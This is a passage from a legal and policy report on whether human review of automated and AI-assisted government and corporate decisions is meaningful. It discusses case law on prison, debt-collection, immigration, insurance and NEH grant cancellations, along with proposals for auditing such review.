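In *Walker v. Bellnier* (2025), the Second Circuit majority found that a jury could reasonably conclude that New York's reviews of a prisoner's isolation were not meaningful. Walker had committed two murders in 1993 and stabbed a senior prison official in 2000. New York isolated him as punishment for about 13 years, then moved him to administrative segregation. Between 2014 and 2019, officials reviewed his case 46 times under the same three-level procedure and kept him in isolation each time.

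Throughout the five years, the prison committee justified its recommendation with one of two nearly fixed passages. Its section on factors for and against release never mentioned Walker's good behaviour, even though other parts of the same reports described him as "appropriate" or "polite and cooperative". Several reports repeated the same grammatical error, "continues to exercises daily". Others gave 2014 as the date of his most recent offence even after he committed another in June 2017, when he swore at an officer who had told him to end a call with his daughter. The wrong date is the most revealing mistake because it favoured Walker. Reviewers looking for reasons to keep him isolated would have had a strong motive to correct it if they had checked.

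The deputy commissioner gave no reasons in at least eight of the 46 reviews, and his staff sometimes filled in the reasons for him in advance. He also finished some reviews months late. Twice he approved a newer review while an older one was still pending, which suggested that the older one no longer mattered.

Walker received nine of his reviews in one batch in January 2019. One described an incident in which he had supposedly become enraged over a package. He wrote back that the officer had done him a favour by keeping the package, and that he had thanked the officer. The committee acknowledged the correction and never mentioned the incident again. He could have corrected the error almost a year earlier if officials had sent him the review on time.

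The majority called the case close. Judge Menashi, dissenting, would have applied the presumption of regularity and assumed that the reviewers had considered Walker's good behaviour even though they did not discuss it. The majority refused to apply the presumption, as the same court had in Proctor's case. It sent the dispute back for a jury to decide and did not itself find that the reviews were a sham. Walker left isolation in March 2022, around the time a new state law limited its use.

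Language models will weaken some of this evidence. An agency could easily produce 46 reports that reach the same conclusion in different words, and nobody would notice any copying. Repeated factual errors would still be useful evidence, since a model that starts from an old report may well carry its mistakes into the next one. Late approvals, blank fields and signs that someone filled in the decision before the reviewer opened the file would also remain useful.

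Prisoners have won some of these cases and lost others. In *McClary v. Kelly*, a jury awarded damages to a New York prisoner after finding that he had received no genuine periodic review, and the U.S. Court of Appeals upheld the verdict in 2001. But in 2014 the Eighth Circuit ruled against KeOndra Chestang, an Arkansas prisoner, because officials had shown with unrebutted evidence that he received the process he was due. Prison Legal News' *Tenth Circuit Holds Due Process Requires Meaningful Segregation Reviews* describes another case, in which an appeals court agreed that a prisoner was entitled to meaningful reviews but held that the officials were immune from damages because the law on reviews in that kind of programme had not been clear enough at the time.

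### Lawyers who sign debt suits in bulk

The prison rulings depend on a constitutional right against the government. A rule for private debt collectors may be more useful for companies that promise human review. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act forbids collectors from falsely implying that a communication comes from a lawyer. Courts have interpreted this to mean that a lawyer who signs a collection letter must have been meaningfully involved in it.

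The leading case is *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), also from the Second Circuit. Philip Jackson was a part-time lawyer for a collection agency that sent about a million letters a year with a mechanical copy of his signature. He approved the standard wording and the general procedure, but he did not look at individual debtors' files or see the letters before they went out. One recipient, who owed $9.42, sued and received $1,000. The court held that Jackson's signature misled her because it implied that a lawyer had considered her case and decided to send the letter.

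The court asked what the signature would lead an ordinary recipient to believe, not whether the letter was accurate or whether she owed the money. In 2005 the same court accepted a letter on a law firm's letterhead that clearly stated that no lawyer had personally reviewed the account. By the same reasoning, a company could avoid misleading people by admitting that nobody had checked an AI decision, but the admission would not satisfy a law or contract that requires someone to check it.

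*Bock v. Pressler & Pressler* (2014) applied the rule to lawsuits. A New Jersey law firm used software and non-lawyers to prepare debt suits, and a lawyer then approved them on a screen. The firm's records showed that he spent about four seconds on the complaint against Daniel Bock, one of 673 he reviewed that day. At that speed, all 673 would have taken about 45 minutes.

Judge Kevin McNulty did not object to a firm using computers and support staff, but he held that a lawyer who signs a complaint implies that they have read it carefully and made a reasonable inquiry into whether the facts and the law support it. He found that four seconds was not enough for that. In 2016 an appeals court set his ruling aside because he had not first decided whether Bock had suffered the kind of harm that allows someone to sue in federal court. It did not hold that four seconds was enough. In 2017 McNulty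 decided that Bock had suffered such harm.

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau settled with the same firm in 2016. The Bureau said the firm had filed more than 500,000 suits between 2009 and 2014, and that its lawyers generally spent less than a few minutes on each, and sometimes less than 30 seconds, though no court tested these figures. The firm and two of its partners agreed to pay $1 million.

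The Bureau lost a similar case in 2018 against Weltman, Weinberg & Reis, an Ohio law firm that sent large numbers of collection letters. After a trial, the judge ruled that the Bureau had not proved that the firm's lawyers lacked meaningful involvement. They had not examined every account before a letter went out, but they had helped design and supervise the process. This is hard to reconcile with *Clomon*, where approving the wording and procedure was not enough. The Ohio lawyers may have done more of this work than Jackson did, but courts also seem to disagree about whether supervising a process counts as reviewing the cases that go through it.

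In 2019, the Bureau proposed protecting lawyers from liability if they personally reviewed a court document and the information supporting it. It dropped the proposal from its final rule the next year, so lawyers still have no official minimum standard for review.

### Fifty immigration appeals in a day

In the strongest contrary case, the reviewer was also working very quickly. Marwan Albathani, a Lebanese Christian, sought asylum in the United States, saying that members of Hezbollah had beaten and threatened him. An immigration judge found his testimony inconsistent and ordered his deportation. He appealed to the Board of Immigration Appeals, which affirmed the result in April 2002 without giving reasons. Rules introduced in 1999 allowed a single Board member to do this in cases that seemed straightforward.

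Albathani challenged the procedure in *Albathani v. INS* (2003), before the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston. By then, the Los Angeles Times' *Speedier Rate of Deportation Rulings Assailed* had reported that one Board member signed more than 50 cases on 31 October, or nearly one every ten minutes if he worked nine hours without a break.

In a correction issued six days after the ruling, the First Circuit stated that, based on its own review, nobody could have reviewed the record of Albathani's hearing in ten minutes. Even so, it held that workload figures alone did not prove that the Board had failed to review his case. The court said that evidence that the Board was systematically breaking its own rules would have made this a different case.

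Albathani's evidence had two weaknesses. The busy day came more than six months after the decision in his own case, and an average hides differences between cases. A member could decide forty simple appeals in a few minutes each and spend several hours on the rest, and staff lawyers could have prepared all of them. The *Bock* records had neither weakness because they showed how long the lawyer had spent on the complaint in dispute.

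Because the Board had given no reasons, the First Circuit reviewed the immigration judge's reasons instead and found that the evidence supported them. So even if the Board member had barely looked at the file, Albathani had already received a hearing and a reasoned decision from a human judge. The woman in the benefits case has had neither. If the official did not review the AI recommendation, no person considered her case, and a court would have less reason to accept a hurried approval.

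Other appeals courts also upheld the Board's short procedure, but some judges soon lost patience with the results. In 2005 Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit, the appeals court in Chicago, wrote that his court had reversed the Board at least in part in 40 per cent of the 136 cases it decided on the merits in the past year. That figure doesn't prove that Board members were skipping files, and it may overstate the Board's overall error rate, since people with weak cases may not have gone to court. But it was better evidence of poor review than the number of cases decided in a day, because it showed that the Board's review was letting mistakes through.

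### Student records and a database search

In a more recent case, US immigration officials used an automated search in the spring of 2025 to compare the names of about 1.3 million foreign students with a national crime database, and got about 6,400 matches. They terminated more than 4,700 students' records in the system that tracks whether foreign students may remain in the country. The database included arrests that had never led to a conviction. Many students had only minor traffic offences or charges that prosecutors had dropped.

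One of them, Akshar Patel, had faced a reckless driving charge that was later dismissed. At a hearing in Washington in April 2025, Judge Ana Reyes examined emails about a list of 734 students that included him. About a day after receiving the list, an official had replied with an instruction to terminate all of them. Reyes said this suggested that nobody had checked the students' records individually.

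The government began restoring the records that month, after students had filed dozens of lawsuits and many judges had issued temporary orders in their favour. In May, Judge Jeffrey White in California blocked the government from arresting affected students or terminating their records again on the same basis while the case continued. White found that the students were likely to succeed, but he had not made a final ruling on whether the terminations were unlawful.

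The size of the database search proved little by itself, since officials could have used the matches as a list of cases to investigate. The email was much stronger evidence because a single instruction covered all 734 people. If the official had opened each record and clicked "terminate" 734 times, Patel would have found it harder to show that nobody had considered his case.

### Health insurers accused of reviewing claims in seconds

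Similar allegations against health insurers remain unproved. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system flagged claims where the treatment did not match the diagnoses that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed the rejections in batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

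Patients sued in California that July. They argued that their insurance plans promised a decision by a doctor and that Cigna had let an algorithm decide instead. Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple code-matching tool that did not use AI and that sped up payment for relatively cheap treatments patients had already received. In March 2025 a judge dismissed some of the claims and let others continue. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if they were true.

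Patients who sued UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, in 2023 allege that the company used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly people would need care after leaving hospital, and that it disciplined employees who departed from the estimates. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge allowed claims for breach of contract to proceed and dismissed most of the others. Proof of the discipline would be evidence that reviewers were not really free to disagree, however long they spent on each case.

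### Which signs decided the cases

Six of these rulings went against the reviewers on the evidence: *KFC*, *Williams*, *Proctor*, *Walker*, *Clomon* and *Bock*. *Proctor* and *Walker* only found enough evidence for a trial. Some of the signs overlap, so the ranking is rough:

1. **What the reviewers admitted about their usual practice** was decisive in four rulings: *KFC*, *Williams*, *Proctor* and *Clomon*.
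2. **Stock, copied or missing reasons** mattered in the three prison rulings. In *Williams* this was the only ground that applied to every official held liable.
3. **A result that the person could not change** mattered in the same three rulings, but in *Williams* it applied to only two officials.
4. **Speed** was decisive only in *Bock*.

Admissions may come first partly because challengers who cannot get them often lose early or never sue. Getting them also requires being allowed to question officials, which *Morgan IV* makes difficult in ordinary challenges to federal agencies. The court in *KFC* got around the problem with a limited order. The prisoners were suing officials over their constitutional rights, so those with lawyers had a chance to question the officials.

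The speed of review may matter more with AI approvals, because the woman's lawyer could ask for the number of seconds the official spent on her file. Albathani had only a newspaper's estimate for a different day.

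## Fourth position: test the whole system, not each approval

Supporters of the fourth position would judge AI review by how many mistakes get through, as Judge Posner judged the Board of Immigration Appeals. They doubt that any file can show that a person thought about a case, since a careless reviewer can leave a signature, good written reasons and a plausible reading time.

In the benefits case, an auditor could take 1,000 of the AI system's recommendations, have experienced staff decide those cases from scratch, and count the mistakes before and after the officials' review. If the system got 50 cases wrong and the officials corrected 40 while introducing few new mistakes, the review is worth having. If they corrected only two, the review has little value, even if they kept each file open for a long time.

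### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that none of these approaches offers reliable protection.

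An agency can escape the first kind of rule by having someone click "approve", because the decision is then no longer solely automated. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and Green cites many experiments in which people accepted bad advice from software or overruled good advice. The documents that require meaningful review do not define it, but they suggest that reviewers should be able to disagree, understand the system and weigh all the evidence themselves. However, many officials can already disagree, explanations sometimes make people trust wrong advice more, and training does not eliminate automation bias.

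Green also objects that a promise of human oversight makes a poor tool look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the program. Green finds this circular, because there is no reason to use the scores if they may not change any sentence, and if they may, the court should have asked whether they were good enough.

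The promise can also shift blame. Detroit police arrested a man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The companies behind the software blamed the police investigation, and so did the police chief, who had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The investigators took the blame for a tool their chief had chosen to use, which is a problem for those who defend the signature because it makes someone responsible.

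Green wants the institution to justify the whole arrangement before using it. He does not want to remove people and let the software decide. An agency would first have to show in writing that an algorithm suits the decision, which is rarely true if the decision requires a lot of individual judgement. It would also need evidence that people can oversee the tool, from experiments first with members of the public and then with the staff who would use it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. Until an agency produced this evidence, everyone would assume that its human oversight did not work, which is roughly the opposite of the presumption of regularity.

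His evidence mostly predates modern language models, and much of it concerns risk scores in criminal justice. He also cites a study in which child welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors. So he makes a better case for testing reviewers than for assuming they will fail. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) similarly calls for asking, whenever someone mentions a "human in the loop", what effect that person has and whether anyone has evidence of it.

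A case from Michigan suggests that human review can reduce errors and still leave a system with far too many. The state's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) report in *Humans in the Loop* that 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong when no human took part, and 44 per cent when one did. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole difference. But anyone checking only whether a person had reviewed each accusation would have passed the second group despite its error rate.

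### What is the reviewer there to do?

Someone has to decide what a reviewer is for before testing the reviewer. Crootof and her co-authors complain that lawmakers rarely say. They identify nine roles, which often overlap. The last column of this table suggests evidence that might suit each role.

| Role | Purpose | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, and allow for unusual circumstances | Fewer wrong results than the software produces alone |
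| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Successful drills and shutdowns |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | An explanation that matches how the system reached the result |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected with respect | A real chance to be heard by someone who considers the case |
| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | A named person with the power, information and time to decide |
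| Stand-in | Show that something has been done about the risks of automation | The person's presence |
| Friction | Slow the system down | The delay added |
| "Warm body" | Preserve a human job | A payroll record |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Users who get the help they need |

The fourth position suits the corrective role best. A reviewer whose job is to catch mistakes must be able to change the result, and an auditor can measure whether the changes are improvements. Careful thought is not enough, because a reviewer could deliberate over every file and still make the decisions worse.

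A low error rate is weak proof of accountability. An official can fairly be blamed for a wrong decision only if they could realistically have made a different one, and the evidence for that is their powers, their caseload and what was on their screen. In 2017, ten sailors died when the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship. The crew had lost track of which station was steering, partly because the display showed this in tiny type. Crootof and colleagues note that the US Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to a modified version of the same navigation system. Holding the captain responsible did not make the system safer.

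Dignity is even harder to measure. Some people think it is disrespectful for a machine to decide something important about a person, even if the machine is right. On that view, the woman in the benefits case is owed an official's attention even if the software makes fewer mistakes than officials do. Others want a human involved so that people can explain unusual circumstances or contest the result. An auditor could partly test this by checking whether claimants who raise a new fact get an answer to it.

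A law can require human review both to correct errors and to respect the person. An agency that proves just that its review corrects errors has met only part of that requirement.

### Caputo's dossier, trigger and deference

Green wrote mainly for legislators. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes rules that courts could apply when people challenge decisions made with AI. The need for such rules is growing, since US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact".

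His first proposal is a Model and System Dossier, a file about the AI system that would join the administrative record whenever the agency relied on that system to make a regulation or decide a case. It would cover:

- what the system does, whether people review its output, and whether they actually use their power to disagree;
- the data used to train it and the data it processes;
- how well it performs, including for different groups of people;
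- how testers tried to make it fail, and what the agency did about the weaknesses they found;
- how the agency will notice if performance gets worse;
- what anyone can reconstruct about the reasoning behind a single decision;
- every change to the system;
- who is responsible for it;
- what an outside supplier refuses to disclose.

The dossier for a high-stakes system would need more detail than one for a program that sorts the post. An agency could reuse much of one dossier across thousands of cases. The woman's lawyer could then argue that the agency had never tested the system on people whose condition comes and goes, a gap the lawyer could not discover from her file alone.

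The second proposal deals with updates. Suppose a supplier replaces the model, and the share of claimants it recommends cutting off rises from 10 to 14 per cent, although the regulations haven't changed. Caputo would ask whether this was a "material model change". He considers whether the update changes outcomes, the factors that drive them, the effect on particular groups, or the basic design of the model. The agency could set thresholds for outcomes in advance. To find out whether the reasoning had changed, it could run the same test cases through both versions and compare the models' internal activity.

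After a material change, the agency would have to update the dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects. That is less than the full public consultation required for a new regulation. But Caputo also argues that an update amends the rule if it changes the standard the agency actually applies, and should then go through the APA's ordinary process for amending rules. He needs this argument because the Supreme Court held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that courts cannot demand more procedure than the APA does. It is unclear where the lighter duty would end and the full process begin, and agencies would have a strong incentive to call their updates minor.

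The trigger also covers only changes to the model. An agency that doubled each official's caseload without changing the software might let through just as many extra mistakes as one that changed the model. If the aim is to test people and software together, a change in caseload should also trigger a new test.

Caputo calls his third proposal "deference to audit". If an agency had kept a proper dossier, tested and monitored its system, and obtained independent confirmation that the system met the required standards, a court would presume that the technical parts of the agency's decision were reasonable. Otherwise, the court would be more sceptical. The presumption of regularity is similar, but agencies get it without first having to meet conditions like these.

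A challenger could still win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed, but not by asserting that AI is unreliable. Judges would check that qualified people had examined the model, starting with the agency's own auditors, and would not have to examine it themselves. Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, would provide an outside check, and a central office would review the systems with the greatest impact.

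Critics could fairly call this more paperwork. Caputo answers that one audit can serve many decisions, so the cost of oversight should grow more slowly than the work overseen. He accepts that his proposal will have failed if audit costs rise in proportion to model complexity.

The dossier proposal leaves a gap for anyone trying to prove human review. The dossier would record whether officials use their discretion, but the court would defer on the technical parts of the decision. An agency might therefore earn deference with an excellent audit of the model and very little evidence about the officials. Testing people as they work with the tool, as Green demands, would supply the missing evidence.

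### Quality control before AI

Benefits agencies checked samples of their decisions long before they had AI. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw studied this in the American Social Security disability scheme, where state examiners decide whether claimants are too ill or injured to work. In a 1974 article and his book *Bureaucratic Justice* (1983), he argued that hearings and appeals could not keep such a large scheme accurate. They help only the people who appeal, nobody appeals against a mistaken award, and a judge who reverses one denial does little to improve later decisions. Mashaw wanted managers to sample both awards and denials, look for patterns in the mistakes and correct the causes. He thought constitutional due process might even require this.

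In the book, Mashaw described three ideas of what makes a benefit decision just. An agency can aim for accurate decisions at a reasonable cost, treat the claimant as a doctor treats a patient, or hear the claimant out and judge what they deserve, as a court might. He thought the disability scheme worked mainly on the first idea and could be defended on that basis. Sampling fits the first idea well but does much less for the other two, which depend on how someone deals with the individual.

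In *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, Haim (2024) uses Mashaw's work to argue that agencies' internal measures have often improved decisions where legislation and lawsuits failed. He expects courts to have similar trouble with AI because they see few cases and focus on individual errors. In *Technological Due Process*, Citron (2008) had already suggested that careful quality control could partly replace some of the protections that automation weakens.

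Mistakes were also hard to define in the disability scheme. In the 1970s the GAO gave the same 221 claims to ten state agencies, and all ten agreed on only about a fifth of them. If experienced examiners differ that much, an auditor who marks a decision as wrong may only be disagreeing with it. The 1,000-case test of the benefits agency would have the same weakness. Auditors could reduce it by having several people decide each case independently, and by counting clear factual errors, such as writing 400 metres instead of 40, separately from differences of judgement.

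The choice of sample matters too. In 1980 Congress ordered federal staff to check a growing share of the states' disability awards before payment, but it set no such quota for denials. An examiner who knows that an award will probably be checked and a denial probably won't has a reason to deny. Congress also ordered a review of decisions by the judges who hear disability appeals, and the agency singled out judges who granted benefits unusually often. In 1984 a federal court criticised this targeting for putting unfair pressure on the judges. An agency that checked only cases where officials disagreed with its AI would put the same kind of pressure on them to agree with it.

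### What a good average can hide

The woman may not care how well the system works for other people. Suppose it decides 10,000 claims and gets 200 wrong, an error rate of 2 per cent. If 400 of the claims come from people whose conditions come and go, and the system gets 120 of those wrong, its error rate is 30 per cent for people like her and under 1 per cent for everyone else. An auditor who reported only the average would give the system a good mark.

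Caputo would require separate results for different groups and types of case, which would expose this problem if someone had thought to define her group. Nobody can define every group in advance, and some mistakes affect only one person, so she still needs a way to challenge the decision in her case. Most supporters of testing would let her keep it, and the doctor's report that says 40 metres would be as useful to her as before. But a judge who has read an impressive audit may be slower to believe that her case went wrong.

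### Rights that belong to one person

Some laws require more than accurate decisions, and no test of the whole system can cure a failure to meet those other requirements. Even if the Australian minister had been right in 99 per cent of visa cases, Chetcuti should still have won, because the statute required the minister to consider his case. The company in *KFC* won because the wrong people had voted, not because they had voted badly.

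To defend judging a system by its average results, supporters of the fourth position can cite *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), in which the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before holding a hearing. The Court said that due process depends on the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". But the Court was deciding how much procedure the Constitution requires, and Eldridge could still have a full hearing afterwards. The Court did not say that an agency with good average results may skip a step that a statute gives to each person.

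A better reply is that a right to individual consideration is worth little if nobody can tell whether officials respect it. A legislature might protect claimants more by requiring measured accuracy and a proper appeal than by requiring a review that may last nine seconds. But replacing the review requirement would take a change in the law, which an agency cannot make alone.

The objection is much weaker when an AI agent does routine work inside a company. Nobody has a right to an engineer's sincere attention to a code change. The company wants the engineer to stop bad changes, so testing whether the engineer stops them is close to directly testing what the company wants. Companies could adopt the fourth position for most of these approvals without giving up anything the law protects, unless a contract or regulation requires individual review.

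### When the quality check is a formality

Quality checks can become a formality as easily as the reviews they are supposed to test. The best evidence comes from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides American veterans' benefits claims. Full-time staff lawyers checked a random 5 to 10 per cent of its judges' draft decisions. When these lawyers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the decision.

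In *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) used data on nearly 600,000 cases to test whether this worked. One of the researchers, David Ames, had run the office that did the checking, according to Stanford Law School's *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System*. Because the Board chose which drafts to check at random, the checked and unchecked cases should have been alike in other respects. If the checks had been catching important errors, fewer of the checked decisions should have ended in an appeal or a reversal, but the researchers found no appreciable difference.

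They concluded from internal records that this was probably by design. The programme also produced the Board's official measure of "accuracy", and meeting that measure conflicted with correcting errors. Every error that a strict checker reports makes the agency's figure look worse. In a companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues studied quality programmes at three agencies and found deep confusion about the programmes' purpose.

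Some of the same researchers still support quality control. They advised the Administrative Conference of the United States on a recommendation about it, and *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (The Regulatory Review, 2022) presents their argument that agencies that follow the recommendation will decide cases more accurately. Their study of the Board also gives supporters of the fourth position a good reply. Someone inspecting individual files would have found qualified lawyers writing memos about legal errors, and might have been impressed. Researchers found the failure only by comparing results across the whole caseload, using appeals and reversals, which the checkers did not control.

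That supports Green, who wants agencies to prove that oversight improves decisions, but it poses a problem for Caputo. The Board had a permanent team, a random sample and an official accuracy figure, so a judge who only confirmed that an audit had taken place could easily have deferred to it. Independent auditors would reduce that risk if they had to report how many errors the checks prevented, and if the court withheld deference when the checks prevented almost none.

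## What the record must contain when AI was used

Researchers had internal data from the Board of Veterans' Appeals, which let them show that its quality checks achieved little. People who challenge a decision in court usually have only what the agency gives them, and the four positions would entitle them to different information. To check the signature, the woman whose benefits stopped needs to know who approved the decision and with what authority. To test the written reasons, she needs the evidence behind the letter. She would need emails, drafts and timings to prove that the official never considered her case, and results from thousands of other people's cases to prove that the whole system lets mistakes through.

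An American judge has now had to decide how much of this an agency must hand over after using ChatGPT.

### How the grants ended

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds scholarship, museums and archives. Congress gave the power to make grants to the NEH's chairperson, who normally has to wait for a recommendation from a council made up largely of private citizens. In early April 2025, more than 1,400 grant holders received notices cancelling their grants, together worth over $100 million. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) sued with two other scholarly associations, and the Authors Guild sued with seven writers and academics. Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for both groups in May 2026 in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*.

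Her opinion describes the process. New executive orders had directed agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". NEH staff went through the grants awarded since January 2021 and rated each one high, medium, low or "N/A" for its connection to these subjects. On 12 March 2025 two young employees of the US DOGE Service, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders and took over. Neither had worked in government or reviewed humanities projects before joining the administration. They relied on the short project descriptions in a spreadsheet, and Cavanaugh told a lawyer that they had not looked at the grant applications.

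Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those that staff had marked "N/A". He gave ChatGPT their descriptions one at a time, with a standard prompt asking whether the project related "at all to DEI". The answer had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters, or about twenty words. He did not define DEI and was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, for old radio broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra, and for an edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome. It also answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a programme in which West Texas veterans would read war literature.

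Fox copied the answers into a column headed "DEI Rationale" in the spreadsheets he used to choose grants, which went to the acting chairman, Michael McDonald. McDonald testified that he did not know anyone had used ChatGPT and did not think AI was an appropriate tool for the job. He looked at the list, and on 1 April he emailed Fox that projects should continue where the stated rationale showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff wrote the notices, typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom with his permission to use his name, and sent them from an address outside the NEH's email system. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived.

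Human review failed here in both ways this report distinguishes. McDonald's review was pro forma, because he noticed some of the mistakes but could do nothing about them. Fox could reject ChatGPT's answers but rubber-stamped them. He called them an "intermediary step", yet neither he nor the government could name one grant he had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT.

Grant holders could not have learned any of this from their letters. One version said that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities, that the NEH was moving its money to the president's agenda, and that the grant "materially fails to comply" with its terms. Nobody had checked whether the grant holders were complying. The letter did not mention DEI or ChatGPT.

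### From 27 documents to about 3,700

The government first produced an administrative record of 27 documents, all from the NEH. (Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a case summary in an online archive of civil rights litigation, gives the number as 23.) None of the documents explained how the grants were selected, who applied the criteria, or what information they looked at.

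On 18 December 2025 McMahon ruled that this was not the whole record. The record had to include everything the decision-makers had considered, directly or indirectly, and some of them were outside the NEH. According to Clearinghouse, she inferred that the search had been inadequate partly from how few documents there were for so many grants. McDonald's sworn statements also showed that DOGE had helped choose the grants. She therefore required material from DOGE and two other government bodies, including a shared spreadsheet that several agencies had used for the review. Four days later she overruled the government's objections to depositions of NEH officials and DOGE staff.

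In January 2026 the government produced about 3,700 more documents and a list of others it was withholding as privileged. These documents and the depositions first revealed the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. The judge concluded that the government had not searched in good faith and had misrepresented the first record as complete.

Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* recounts that the government insisted it presumptively did not have to produce anything beyond the administrative record, even though the judge had already ordered that the case would not be limited to that record. By February, she had lost patience and wrote "Produce the documents now" on one of the plaintiffs' motions.

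An honest agency could also have left ChatGPT out of the first record. Agencies usually compile a record by asking the responsible officials what they considered, and McDonald would have listed a spreadsheet with a column of reasons. He could have sworn truthfully that, as far as he knew, nobody had used AI. The prompt and the original answers were in the files of someone in a different part of the government.

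### What the judge decided

McMahon held that the cancellations were unlawful on three grounds:

1. They violated the First Amendment, because DOGE had selected grants for viewpoints it associated with DEI and for their association with the Biden administration.
2. They violated the equal protection guarantee in the Fifth Amendment, because DOGE had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation to select grants.
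3. DOGE officials had made the decisions, and Congress had given them no authority to do so.

She ordered the government to withdraw the notices and barred it from cancelling the same grants again on similar grounds. She did not order it to pay anyone immediately, because a claim for the money itself may belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government.

She did not hold that the cancellations were "arbitrary and capricious" under the APA. That phrase appears near the start of her opinion, in her list of the plaintiffs' arguments. The American Council of Learned Societies' *[Proposed] Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) also uses it, about closing programmes, firing staff and refusing to spend money, but in July 2025 she had dismissed the claims about dismantling the agency. The Authors Guild group still had an APA claim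 about the grants themselves. She left it undecided because recent Supreme Court emergency orders had cast doubt on whether she could hear it, and because winning it would have gained the plaintiffs nothing more.

So the case does not settle whether twenty words from ChatGPT can count as a reasoned explanation, nor does it make the use of AI unlawful. Its clearest ruling on AI is that classifications the government adopts from an AI are the government's own for constitutional purposes. The government had argued that any discrimination in the classifications in this case was ChatGPT's doing. The judge pointed out that lawyers caught filing citations invented by AI could offer the same excuse, but that most of them had accepted their punishment instead. The ruling should worry any agency whose defence is that it merely followed the system's recommendation.

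McDonald's typed signature did not save the cancellations. The judge called his name "a fig leaf" and gave little weight to his later testimony that he had been "the final decider", because his own email contradicted it and he could not explain why some grants had survived. Supporters of the first position can fairly reply that they never defended using a signature to hide someone else's decision. But the letters looked properly signed, and the grant holders needed emails and testimony to prove who had really decided. Even a rule that accepts signatures therefore has to let challengers find out who made the decision.

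The government appealed to the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026, and Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in late August. In *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of the Arts Funding* (2026), ACLS describes its separate appeal over the closure of NEH offices and programmes.

### When a challenger can get more than the agency files

The APA requires courts to review "the whole record." In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), a dispute over a rejected application to open a bank, the Supreme Court explained that judges should normally rely on the record that existed when the agency decided, not on a new one made in court. Under this rule, the agency cannot strengthen its case with evidence it gathered later, and the challenger normally cannot obtain officials' files or question the officials.

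Courts presume that the agency's record is complete, but a challenger can ask to add two kinds of material. Lawyers often call both requests "supplementing" the record. The first is material that officials considered but the agency left out. To get it added, the challenger needs solid grounds for believing that it exists and that the decision-makers considered it, directly or through their staff. The second is material that officials never considered, such as a new expert report. Courts rarely admit this kind, but they may do so when the record is too thin to explain the decision or when there is good evidence of bad faith.

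Depositions are even harder to get, because *Overton Park* requires a strong showing of bad faith where officials made findings at the time. Timing can matter too. In the census case, the Supreme Court said the trial judge had allowed questioning too early, when he should only have ordered the record completed. But it said the papers the government then added largely justified the questioning, and the error did not affect the outcome.

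Several advantages helped the humanities plaintiffs get past these limits. They could point to 27 documents for more than 1,400 grants and to sworn statements that mentioned DOGE. They also brought constitutional claims, which depend partly on why officials acted, and many courts are more willing to allow discovery on such claims. The plaintiffs were also organisations with thousands of members and good lawyers.

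The woman in the benefits case has much less evidence. Her file looks complete because it contains her medical reports, a decision letter and an approval. If the official pasted her doctor's report into a chatbot and copied the answer into the letter, the file might not show it. Her lawyer could ask a judge for the prompt only with some evidence that it existed, and the best evidence would be the material the agency had left out. An insider might tell her, or the letter might contain a mistake that only software would make. Otherwise she would probably have to accept the file as it is.

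Government lawyers would defend these limits by pointing to the cost. If every claimant could demand a search for stray prompts, an agency that decides a million cases a year would spend more on searching than on deciding. That is a good argument against depositions and broad email searches in routine cases, but a much weaker one against disclosing material that the agency's software could have saved to the file automatically.

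### The privilege for internal deliberation

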